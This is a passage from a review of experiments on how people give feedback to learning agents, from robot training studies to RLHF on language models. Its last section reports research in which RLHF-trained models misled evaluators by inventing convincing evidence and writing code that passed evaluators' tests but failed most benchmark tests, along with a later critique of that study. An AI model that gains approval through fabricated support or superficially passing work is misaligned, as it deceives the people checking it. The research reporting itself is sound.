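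In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal reported how 18 people trained Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Participants could guide Sophie only by dragging the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and 1, which they could do at any time. They were told that clicking on an object first would make the message about that object, but the learning algorithm ignored the object and treated every message as a reward for the whole situation.

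Ordinary reinforcement learning treats a reward as a response to what has just happened, and the instructions described the messages as feedback. Even so, eight of the 18 participants aimed fewer than half of their object messages at the object Sophie had last used. The clearest evidence of what they meant is that 15 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. Sophie had done nothing there that deserved praise, so these rewards could only mean "use this next". The separate guidance channel that Thomaz and Breazeal tried gives people another way to direct Sophie's next action.

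Participants also praised more than they punished. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most people favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have given up on punishment because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it. The team planned to make Sophie undo its last action after a negative message, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up, so that trainers could see an effect.

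Participants worked out some of how Sophie learned without being told. Many tried the object messages, stopped using them, and correctly told interviewers that they "did not seem to be working". Many also noticed that Sophie improved in sudden jumps. Once they realised that their earlier rewards had helped, they sent more, but this algorithm benefits less from late rewards than from early ones.

A sentence of explanation at the start might have corrected the timing, but no participants received one. The experiment recorded how people give feedback and did not compare different conditions. Trainers may not need an explanation at all, since 17 of the 18 taught Sophie the task. However, the participants had more experience with machine learning than most people do, and the task was small.

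### Questions that show what a robot has learned

When a robot asks a trainer to compare two clips, the trainer may draw conclusions about the robot from the question. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, give the example of a robot that has learned to stack dishes but not how high above the table to carry them. To learn about height as fast as possible, it might show one low route that stacks the dishes and one high route that leaves them scattered. The answer would be informative, but the trainer would wrongly conclude that the robot hadn't learned to stack. If both routes ended in a neat stack, the question would show more accurately what the robot had learned.

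Habibian and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. They describe what the robot has learned by a list of numbers, z, which contains the average and the spread of each feature in the behaviour the robot would currently choose. They describe a question Q in the same way, using the clips it contains, and assume that people expect the two lists to match:

$$P(Q \mid z) \propto \exp\left(-\lVert(\mu_Q, \sigma_Q) - z\rVert^2\right)$$

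Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the averages and spreads for the question. Suppose the robot always stacks the dishes, so its distance from the stack has an average and spread of 0, while its carrying height has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. A question whose two routes both end in a neat stack, with heights of 0.2 and 0.8, matches these values exactly and scores e⁰ = 1. If the high route instead leaves the dishes 0.6 away from the stack, the average and spread of the distance both rise to 0.3. The squared difference is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the question scores e⁻⁰·¹⁸ ≈ 0.84. The trainer should find this question less typical of a robot that knows how to stack.

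The robot can then score each question by adding the information it expects from the answer to the probability that the trainer would assign to the robot's true state of learning, with a weight on the second quantity. Habibian and colleagues prove that if people answer consistently, the robot gradually moves towards questions that reveal what it has learned, because each new answer provides less new information.

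In an online test of the idea, 50 people watched a robot arm's questions about three preferences: how high to move, how far to stay from a ball, and whether to finish above a bowl. After each set of three questions, participants rated how well the robot understood each preference. Without being told what the robot knew, they correctly rated it as less sure about the preferences it had not learned. A second survey of 50 people found no significant difference between questions that varied two uncertain features together and questions that varied one at a time. Both surveys used only questions chosen to be revealing, so they show that people can interpret such questions but not that ordinary questions are worse. They measured the trainer's understanding, not the quality of feedback.

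Habibian and colleagues also ran simulations and studies in which people worked with a robot in person. Robots that balanced the two aims learned as quickly as those that asked only the most informative questions, and people understood better what the robots had learned. Designers can therefore keep trainers informed without slowing the robot's learning. The results are weaker support for the claim that informed trainers teach better, because the balanced questions also worked well with simulated trainers, whose answers did not depend on what they had understood about the robot. So the robots could have learned as quickly from real people even if better understanding did not improve people's answers.

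### Telling the trainer where to look

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, came closer to a direct test by training the same kind of robot with and without an explanation. Their robot first learns from demonstrations, but people can't attend to everything while demonstrating a task. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug upright but forget to keep it away from a laptop. The robot identifies the neglected feature and asks the trainer to compare routes, adding a short explanation that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and a request to focus on that.

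Twelve people each worked under four conditions, which varied whether they had the explanation and whether the robot's initial estimate of the reward was corrected. The correction discarded whatever the demonstrations implied about the neglected feature and gave little weight to irrelevant objects. The experimenters told participants the task's four goals and showed them three good routes. Participants then answered ten comparisons for each of two neglected features. Merker and colleagues selected the routes that the learned reward rated highest and scored them by the true reward.

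The explanation and the correction each significantly improved this score, and the explanation helped more when the robot had corrected its estimate. Participants found explained questions easier to answer, understood their purpose better and reported a lower workload. They did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they showed no significant preference when they ranked the four conditions at the end.

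This is the strongest evidence among these experiments that an explanation can improve what an agent learns, though it comes from 12 people and one simulated task. The explanation was also much simpler than the ones Retzlaff and colleagues recommend. It directed people's attention to a feature without showing how the robot's policy worked or why the robot had chosen a route. It was always correct because the experimenters told the system which features had been neglected. A deployed robot would have to identify those features itself and could direct people's attention to the wrong ones.

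Some of the improvement from Merker and colleagues' method could come from a change in the algorithm rather than from people's answers. When the robot asks the trainer to focus on the laptop, it also assumes that the trainer ignores everything else, and it chooses questions and interprets answers based on that assumption. The correction to the initial estimate, which requires nothing extra from the trainer, had a slightly larger effect than the explanation.

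Their simulations also show how the explanation can do harm. The squares of the reward's weights here can add up to at most 1, so raising one weight eventually lowers the others. Suppose the right weights are 0.8 for keeping the mug upright and 0.6 for avoiding the laptop, and the robot has already learned the first from demonstrations. If a trainer then compares routes only by their distance from the laptop, the answers contain no information about how much that distance matters relative to a spill. The weight for avoiding the laptop might climb to 0.95, which leaves at most about 0.31 for keeping the mug upright. The robot could then tip the coffee to get slightly farther from the laptop.

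Something similar happened with simulated trainers who followed the explanation perfectly. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, the robot's score peaked after a few comparisons and then fell. Without the correction to its initial estimate, a robot that gave explanations finished with a lower score than one that gave none in all four settings tested. Some human participants noticed the problem. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another "liked balancing" the features. But a person who ignores the instruction causes a different problem, because the algorithm will treat a judgement about the whole route as one about the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the instruction as the robot learns, but they have not tested this with people.

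### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm expects

A more ambitious approach is to teach trainers the standard the algorithm will use to interpret their choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports several experiments meant to get people to compare clips by partial return, which is the reward collected within the clip, or by regret, which also accounts for where the agent ends up.

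The main task was a delivery game on a grid. In a simple version, a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose it starts ten moves away, so the best possible score is 40. In one clip it drives three moves towards the destination, and in the other it drives three moves away and picks up a coin. The clips score −3 and −2, so the second has the higher partial return. But the first ends seven moves from the destination, where the vehicle can still gain up to 43 points, for a total of 40. The second ends 13 moves away, where it can gain at most 37, for a total of 35. The first clip is therefore better when judged by regret, because its moves lose none of the best possible score, while those in the second lose 5 points.

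In the first experiment, the interface displayed one of these numbers next to each clip. After exclusions, 39 people saw partial return, 43 saw regret, and a control group of 42 saw only the clips. The experimenters did not tell anyone to use the numbers, but the choices of people who saw them matched the displayed standard significantly better than the control group's did. The experimenters also fitted reward functions to the choices and tested the resulting policies. Policies from both groups that saw numbers were near-optimal more often than the control group's, except that with the largest training sets, the partial-return group only matched the control. But calculating the numbers requires the true reward function, and a developer who had that would not need trainers.

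The second experiment tested a method developers could use in practice. The experimenters taught one group of ten people to calculate partial return and another group of ten to calculate regret, let them practise with feedback, and asked each person to compare 50 pairs of clips without displaying the numbers. A third group of ten received only the ordinary instructions. Both kinds of training changed people's choices as intended. Regret training led to near-optimal policies more often than no training, but partial-return training led to comparatively poor ones. One possible reason, based on the formal models, is that people who count only the reward within a clip stop favouring clips that end nearer the destination, so their answers contain less information.

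In the third experiment, people learned one of the standards in the delivery game and then applied it in a new game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. This is closer to a real project, where developers can't teach people with the reward function they are trying to discover. Partial-return training carried over to the new game, but training in regret, the standard that had produced better agents, did not. The regret group's choices fitted the regret model slightly worse than the control group's, though the difference wasn't significant. The regret group also reported more difficulty staying focused and following the standard than the partial-return group did. The experimenters suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game had tired them out.

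A fourth experiment changed only the wording of the question on the screen, which is much easier than running a training course. The new wording moved people's choices towards the intended standard, but the effects were statistically significant only for some standards in some settings.

Whether this kind of steering improves feedback or distorts it depends on what the trainer wanted. The experimenters aimed to change how people used a reward function without changing the function itself, and they could check the outcome because they had given everyone the same function. In ordinary use, the reward function is in the trainer's head. Suppose someone marks down a delivery robot for swerving close to a child, and then a training course teaches them to judge clips by progress towards the destination. If they stop marking down the swerve, their choices may fit the algorithm's formula better, but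 the developer no longer learns about their objection. Nobody could tell from the choices alone whether the course had corrected a misunderstanding or suppressed a preference.

Telling people that their answers will train a system can also change those answers. The same paper cites work by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes went against their own judgement to teach the system norms they considered desirable. An employer who wants a fair hiring system might welcome this, but a developer trying to predict people's choices would get worse data.

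A better fit between people and a formula is therefore poor evidence that their feedback has improved. Partial-return training improved the fit but still led to poor policies. Merker and colleagues' simulated trainers attended to exactly what the robot asked for, and their robots sometimes got worse. The case for steering people towards the regret formula is stronger because doing so led to better policies, but so far the evidence comes mainly from one game whose rules the trainers already knew.

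### Seeing more of the agent's behaviour

Trainers may also benefit from seeing more of what the agent does. The usual interface for comparisons shows two clips chosen by the system. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that displays all the recorded behaviour as a branching diagram, with similar clips close together. The diagram marks the comparisons the trainer has already made and suggests new ones. The trainer puts clips into two groups and chooses the better group, so one decision produces several preferences.

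Ten people who used reinforcement learning in their daily work trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by giving feedback for 21 minutes with each interface. The experimenters told them to prefer movement to the right and to use the robot's height as a tiebreaker. The trained robots earned an average true reward of 1,043 with the new interface and 648 with the usual one. Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim that this difference is statistically significant, because the sample was small. The new interface produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions.

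With the new interface, people gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time, and 10.8% of these contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for ordinary pairs. They rated the interface as more efficient and useful but harder to use, and one participant called it "more cognitively demanding". Kompatscher and colleagues warn that careless trainers can add more noise when each decision produces several preferences.

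These results don't show how much the overview helped, because participants also compared groups and chose some of the comparisons themselves. The extra preferences alone could have produced better policies, even if nobody understood the robot any better. Kompatscher and colleagues examined this in six simulated environments, allowing every method the same number of preferences. Simulated trainers that explored the behaviour averaged a normalised reward of 0.92, compared with 0.58 for those that compared pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those that compared only the groups suggested by the system averaged about 0, significantly worse than those that compared pairs.

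This suggests that choosing good comparisons matters more than grouping clips. But the simulated explorers chose their comparisons by looking up the true rewards, which no human trainer can do. Testing the effect of the overview would require another group of people who compared groups of clips without seeing the diagram.

### Whether trainers can tell that their feedback helped

After giving feedback, a trainer may have to decide whether to keep the new version of the agent. *Assessing Policy Updates* studied this decision with 280 people online. They watched an agent on a grid and corrected any moves they disagreed with. The agent earned points for some coloured balls and lost points for others and for entering lava. The system then selected the policy that best matched the corrections from a small set of ready-made ones. This happened five times. The experimenters told everyone that an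 update could make the agent better or worse.

Three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the grid where participants had made their corrections, another on a random grid, and the third on the grid where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group could not reject the new policy and received only a notice that the agent had changed.

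In the control group, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the grid where people had given feedback, but only 65% improved its average score across 18 grids. An update could therefore look successful to the trainer but make the agent worse overall. When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the grid with the largest difference between the two policies chose the better policy 72.7% of the time. People who saw the grid they had corrected did so only 42.0% of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates.

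The recording this last group watched was accurate, but it showed the grid where their corrections were most likely to have worked, and they were misled because they treated success there as evidence about all the other grids. It was the better display for judging performance on that grid alone. When an update was an improvement, 89.8% of their choices were correct for that grid, compared with 77.7% among people who saw the largest difference.

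Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three displays, so asking people whether they were satisfied would not have exposed the over-reliance. People who saw the corrected grid agreed more strongly that the display had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent, with a rating of 5.06 out of 7 compared with 4.55 for the grid with the largest difference. They had some reason to agree, since they could see a direct link between a correction and its result, but this did not protect them from over-reliance. The paper cites a similar finding by Zhang and colleagues, in which people often kept trusting a system even when an update had reduced its performance.

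At the end, participants could earn a bonus by playing a round themselves or letting the agent play. Among people who had seen the largest differences, those who let the agent play had better agents than those who chose to play themselves. The other groups showed no such pattern. Seeing the largest differences therefore seems to have helped people decide when to trust the agent, which is more useful than raising trust regardless of how good the agent is.

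The final agents in this group averaged 9.77 points, compared with 8.11 in the control group and 9.02 in the group that saw random grids. But these scores are weak evidence of whether the displays improved people's corrections. The corrections only selected a policy from a fixed set, so people could get a better agent by rejecting bad updates, even if they corrected moves no better than before.

The method is also hard to use in practice because the system found the grid with the largest difference by comparing the policies using the true scoring rule, which a developer who depends on human feedback usually lacks. A learned reward model could replace that rule, but it might select the wrong examples. If it rewarded brightness instead of progress towards a door, it would give two equally bright routes similar scores even if only one reached the door, so the trainer might never see that difference.

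### Explanations tested without any feedback

In many experiments on explaining agents, participants predict or describe the behaviour of an agent that has already finished learning. These experiments can show whether an explanation conveys anything, which is relevant to training because a trainer who expects the wrong behaviour from an agent can teach it badly. But the participants don't train an agent themselves, and a person may correctly predict that a car will change lanes without knowing whether to praise it or how the learner will use the praise.

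In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) trained extra models alongside an agent to track how strongly each source of reward or danger affected it in different places. If a user asks why a robot took the longer way round a wall, the system can answer that the shorter way passes close to some stairs. People who received these explanations predicted the agent's behaviour better than people who received other standard kinds, and found the explanations more understandable and useful. A user could respond by blocking off the stairs, but the experiment did not test whether people who had read the explanation would give the robot better feedback.

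In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) generate explanations that describe a situation in which the agent would have acted differently. They point out that such explanations can mislead people. For example, a system might explain that an agent would have gone to a door if it had first picked up a red key, even though the agent's policy strongly prefers a blue key and it would hardly ever pick up the red one. Their method favours situations that the agent is likely to reach, can reach in few steps, and will probably respond to as described. In their user study, in which again nobody gave the agent feedback, these explanations helped people understand and predict agents better than those of an earlier method did.

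In a 2019 experiment, Anderson and colleagues showed non-experts an agent in a strategy game with saliency maps, bars that broke down the reward the agent expected from each action, both, or neither. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) report in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* that only the combination significantly improved people's understanding compared with no explanation. A saliency map alone, as in Retzlaff and colleagues' proposed forestry display, may therefore not be enough to help trainers understand an agent.

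Amitai and colleagues then tested a different combination, using agents that drove a car on a motorway and gave different weights to speed, lane changes and the right-hand lane. One display showed the car's actual route next to the route it would have taken after its second-choice action. Another showed the expected rewards as bars. In the first study, 115 people each used one display, judged which of two factors an agent weighted more heavily, and rated their satisfaction out of 7.

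| Display | Correct judgements | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Selected driving scenes only | 31% | 5.40 |
| Scenes with the alternative route | 42% | 4.90 |
| Scenes with reward bars | 45% | 5.06 |
| Scenes with both | 64% | 5.29 |

People who saw the alternative route together with the bars made significantly more correct judgements than people who saw any other display. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between displays, though the people who saw only the driving scenes gave the highest average rating and made the fewest correct judgements.

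In a second study, 49 people tried the three displays that contained explanations. They were right 63% of the time with the combination, 48% with the bars and 40% with the alternative route. But 28 of them ranked the alternative route first, even though the group made the most mistakes with it, and 26 ranked the combination last. Some found the combination confusing, and Amitai and colleagues suspect that it overloaded people.

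## Experiments in which trainers explain their feedback

Trainers can also explain their feedback to the agent. A person who presses −1 because a car failed to brake can add that it should have braked for the stop sign. Retzlaff and colleagues discuss these explanations together with those given to trainers, but even if an agent learns faster from a trainer's reasons, the trainer may still not know how it perceived the road or used their feedback.

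Trainers need to know something about the task to give reasons, but Guan, Verma and colleagues argue in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that this takes no more expertise than saying "good" or "bad". Someone who couldn't name the best steering angle can usually tell whether the car should have braked and which object was the reason.

### Marking the part of the picture that matters

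Guan and colleagues built this idea into EXPAND, a method for agents that learn from images. The agent learns from the game's ordinary reward and also from a trainer, as follows:

1. Every few attempts, the system replays a recent one as a video.
2. The trainer presses a key to call an action good or bad, and draws boxes around the objects that matter. Software that detects and tracks objects suggests the boxes, so in a driving game the trainer mostly removes irrelevant ones.
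3. The system applies the press and the boxes to the frames it showed between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier.
4. It makes five copies of each judged image and blurs everything outside the boxes, with a different blur in each copy.
5. It trains the network to agree with the trainer on the original and the copies, and to give each action the same value in all of them.

Suppose the network values braking at 2.0 and accelerating at 2.3, and the trainer calls braking good. The penalty is the 0.3 gap between them, and training reduces it until braking has the highest value. If the trainer calls the top-rated action bad, training lowers its value to at least 0.05 below that of the next best action. A separate penalty applies if blurring some trees changes the value of braking from 2.0 to 1.5, because the network must have been relying on the trees.

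EXPAND treats a trainer's feedback as a judgment of whether the action is right, regardless of what the agent usually does. Its trainers therefore don't have to keep track of the agent's current policy, whereas COACH's trainers ideally would.

Guan and colleagues first tested EXPAND with a simulated trainer on a small taxi game and four Atari games. Fully trained agents supplied the verdicts, and hand-written programs drew the boxes, for example around the ball and both paddles in Pong. In the taxi game and Pong, EXPAND needed 35% less experience than methods that used only verdicts to learn a nearly optimal policy, and therefore fewer verdicts. In Enduro, a driving game, it took 80,000 samples to reach a steady score above 60, while a version of TAMER took 120,000. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the same algorithm without boxes.

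The position of the boxes seems to explain the gains. When the team blurred or cropped images without regard to the boxes, the extra images did not help, and in some games they made the agent worse. Even a correct explanation can be useless if the algorithm handles it badly, as the team found when it tried two other ways of using the boxes. Training a second network to predict the boxes and hiding the rest of the image improved results only in Pong. When the team instead penalised the agent for differences between its saliency map and the trainer's boxes, the agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games.

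In the test with people, three graduate students trained agents on Enduro for up to 30 minutes at a time, with three runs per method. They gave an average of 2,026 judgements with boxes or 2,405 without. Guan and colleagues report that the agents learned significantly better from the explained judgements, and conclude that explaining takes the trainer little extra effort. But 2,026 judgements in 30 minutes is more than one a second, so the totals probably count every frame that a press covered, which would make them a poor measure of effort. The better results for the same amount of time are more persuasive, though three runs are very few.

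The suggested boxes came from the object detector, not the agent's network, so they didn't show the students what the agent was relying on. Any benefit from the explanations therefore didn't depend on the students knowing this.

### "This would have been right if..."

A counterfactual can also explain a trainer's judgement. In *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021), a trainer who has just given −1 can add what would have earned +1. The trainer can change the action ("going left would have been right here") or the situation ("going forward would have been right if you had been facing the door"). This gives the agent a second example, and training also pushes the network's internal representations of the two cases apart. Counterfactuals should help most early in training, when the agent rarely reaches the situations that a competent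 one would.

Karalus and Lindner tested this with a simulated trainer on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and finding a goal in a grid. They scored each method by how far its performance fell short of perfect over all of training. Agents with counterfactual feedback learned faster than plain TAMER, mainly early on, but all the methods reached the same level with enough training. Naming a better action worked best. Naming a better situation worked poorly in some tasks, and did not reliably match plain TAMER when the simulated trainer made random mistakes.

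To check whether counterfactuals help only by giving the agent more data, the experimenters gave some agents an extra example that was correct but unrelated to what the agent had just done. These agents learned more slowly than agents given counterfactuals. However, the experimenters had also switched off the part of training that pushes the two cases apart, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of a relevant example.

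The counterfactual "Going left would have been right here" is also very close to an ordinary correction. Karalus and Lindner acknowledge the similarity but did not compare counterfactuals with corrections, so their best result supports corrections as much as explanations. They did not measure how much extra work it would take a person to give counterfactuals. They suggest that people could speak them, or drag objects around a picture of the grid to show the situation they have in mind.

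### Reasons attached to a preference

A preference between two clips doesn't show which moment decided it. Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, proposed that the trainer also mark the important steps. The system calculates how strongly the reward model's output at each step depends on its input, and applies a penalty if this pattern differs from the trainer's marks. If a robot stumbles at step 30 of a 50-step clip and the trainer marks that step, the reward model should respond most strongly there. Guan and colleagues' agents failed when they had to match a saliency map to the trainer's boxes, but Karalus applied this kind of matching to the reward model and didn't change how the policy was trained.

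With 700 comparisons from a simulated trainer, the marks raised average performance during training for all three simulated robots, but the improvement was clear only for Hopper, the one-legged robot. For the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped, and the agents eventually reached the same reward with or without marks. The marks came from an automatic explanation method applied to a policy that could already do the task, a source no real trainer would have. Karalus concedes that the simulated trainer is a weakness, but argues that a study with a few people could not have shown the gains with statistical confidence.

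A trainer can also say which features decided a choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) assumes that any feature the trainer doesn't mention was irrelevant. Suppose a trainer picks a small harmless mushroom over a large poisonous one and gives poison as the reason. The system swaps the sizes and adds a new comparison in which the large harmless mushroom is chosen over the small poisonous one. With three unmentioned features, it can make seven new comparisons from one answer.

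Explanations from the trainer could prevent a reward model from rewarding brightness because the door is next to a window. If the trainer says they chose a clip based on distance to the door, the system can swap the brightness of the two clips and keep the same answer. A model that rewards brightness will then no longer fit the answers, so the trainer corrects it without knowing that anything was wrong. But the system must already treat brightness as a separate feature, and the trainer must mention everything important. If someone cares about size but mentions only poison, the system will invent comparisons they would disagree with. Peng and colleagues found in a user study that asking for these explanations did not significantly increase people's effort.

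Evidence from reasons given by people is still limited. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected human answers to 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot's routes, tagged with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They trained their reward model to predict the tags as well as the choices. They also tested *regularisation*, which here penalises learned rewards that are large or change abruptly and requires nothing from the trainer. The robot learned from the task's own reward plus the learned human reward, weighted at 0.1 or 0.2. Three people then compared the resulting routes without knowing which method had produced them.

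| What the reward model learned from | Success, weight 0.1 | Blind approval, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Blind approval, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

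Reasons helped a great deal compared with choices alone, but regularisation alone did better than reasons alone in every column. Adding reasons to regularisation raised the success rate at one weight and lowered it at the other. This may be because both methods mainly stop the reward model from fitting chance patterns in a small set of answers. If so, a developer could get most of the benefit without asking anyone for reasons.

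### Telling the agent what to do next

Advising an agent on what to do next gives it more information than judging its last action, though the advice doesn't include a reason. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) compares how people give these two kinds of feedback. Twenty students with no experience of machine learning helped an agent drive an underpowered car out of a valley. The experimenters explained to everyone beforehand that the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. At each step, participants had half a second to press one of two keys. Ten of them agreed or disagreed with the agent's last action, and the other ten told it to go left or right next.

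The students who gave advice did so on more than twice as many steps as those who gave verdicts, and were right almost twice as often. Both differences were significant (p = 0.037 for steps and p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for accuracy). The students who gave advice also responded at nearly twice the rate, but the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues counted it as significant by raising the threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of another difference they report as significant. Most students in both groups were happy with how much time they had spent.

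Bignold and colleagues think slow reactions caused much of the gap in accuracy. Pressing "left" one step late is usually still correct, because the best action changes only when the car changes direction, but pressing "disagree" one step late judges a different action, and an untrained agent's actions are largely random. Consistent with this explanation, people who gave advice made most of their mistakes in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. An algorithm that allowed for reaction time, as TAMER and COACH do, might therefore narrow the gap.

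To give a verdict, a trainer must also watch what the agent has just done, whereas these participants could give good advice by following a rule about the car. Advice may therefore require less understanding of the agent and more knowledge of the task, which the experimenters had supplied. The experiment did not compare how well the two agents learned. *CueLearner* (2025) describes a compromise called *relative feedback*, in which the trainer indicates how to improve an action, for example by turning further left, without needing to know the best action.

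### How well simulated trainers represent people

The gains from counterfactuals and marked steps were all measured with simulated trainers, as were most of EXPAND's results. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, measured how much a simulated trainer can differ from people. Their agent practises varied behaviours, and a trainer labels each one as a particular useful kind or as irrelevant. In a navigation task with four target areas, the researchers supplied 400 labels themselves in about 20 minutes, and these disagreed with the simulated labels 30% of the time.

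Some of this disagreement was chance, because the simulated trainer chooses partly at random and would sometimes contradict its own labels. Hussonnois and colleagues considered a difference in standards more important. The simulated trainer rejected paths that came close to a target area but stayed outside it, while people often accepted them. The behaviours the agent learned from the two sets of labels still looked similar to the researchers. But the researchers had designed the task, and people new to it might have disagreed with the simulation more often.

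People's preferences can also differ from a simulated trainer's. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots with each clip's total true reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most volunteers chose the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect. A simulated trainer that answers from the true reward would normally choose the clip with the higher total.

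Reasons are probably harder to simulate than labels or choices. The program that drew EXPAND's boxes in Pong always included the ball and both paddles. A person might keep forgetting one of the paddles, and EXPAND would then train the network to ignore it. Karalus and Lindner tested random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many answers, but a trainer who always overlooks the same object keeps teaching the agent the same error.

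## Experiments with people judging language models

A trainer can read every word of a chatbot's answer and still be unable to tell whether it is right. Checking a summary requires reading the original document, checking a program requires running it on awkward inputs, and checking a claim about a drug requires some pharmacology. People who judge text often lack only time or expertise, whereas a trainer who watches a robot may not know what its sensors detected, and the trainers in Lang and colleagues' formal models can't see part of what happened.

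People who can't check an answer can still judge how it sounds. If they reward answers for sounding right, RLHF will train the language model to give answers that sound right.

### How confidence affects ratings

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how different errors affect the overall scores that raters give. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. A refusal to answer lowered the overall score most. False facts, and statements that misrepresented the material in the request, lowered it much less.

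As an attention check, the experimenters included some answers a model had written for a different request. Raters scored these below the answer shown alongside them more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly reading. But they also marked the misplaced answers as containing more false facts and more self-contradictions, although neither depends on what the user asked. Once people decide an answer is bad, they seem to find other faults in it too.

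In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and contained fewer claims. The researchers admit their own checks are not strictly unbiased.

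Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. This doesn't show that sounding confident raises the quality score, because better answers may also justify more confidence. Llama 2 13B, trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models with the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

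### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training language models on human approval makes their wrong answers harder to catch. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the text but had only three minutes to decide. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it. They could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them whether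 an output came from before or after RLHF.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming problems, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

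| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the second, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

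Carelessness doesn't explain the errors, since evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it (558 seconds compared with 540). After RLHF, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. Incorrect programs were harder to follow, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote for it but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the models improved at both tasks and misled people far less often.

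These results became a standard example of RLHF going wrong, but a later re-examination weakens them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the texts drastically during training. They used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question, and in about 86–88% of cases it was not. The reward model received none of the text. The language model therefore had almost no way to learn which answer was right, and could gain reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

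They then gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full text therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the reasoning step may explain why the decline disappeared.

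Chandna and colleagues reran only the setting with general preferences and did not repeat the experiment with people. The truncation was less severe in the programming task, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a deliberate imitation of real raters, who can't read everything. This defence has some merit, since a reward model can't learn much about what is true from the feedback of people who never check the text. But real raters can check some answers, and the rerun suggests that a model learns to give correct answers when doing so is a practical way to earn reward.

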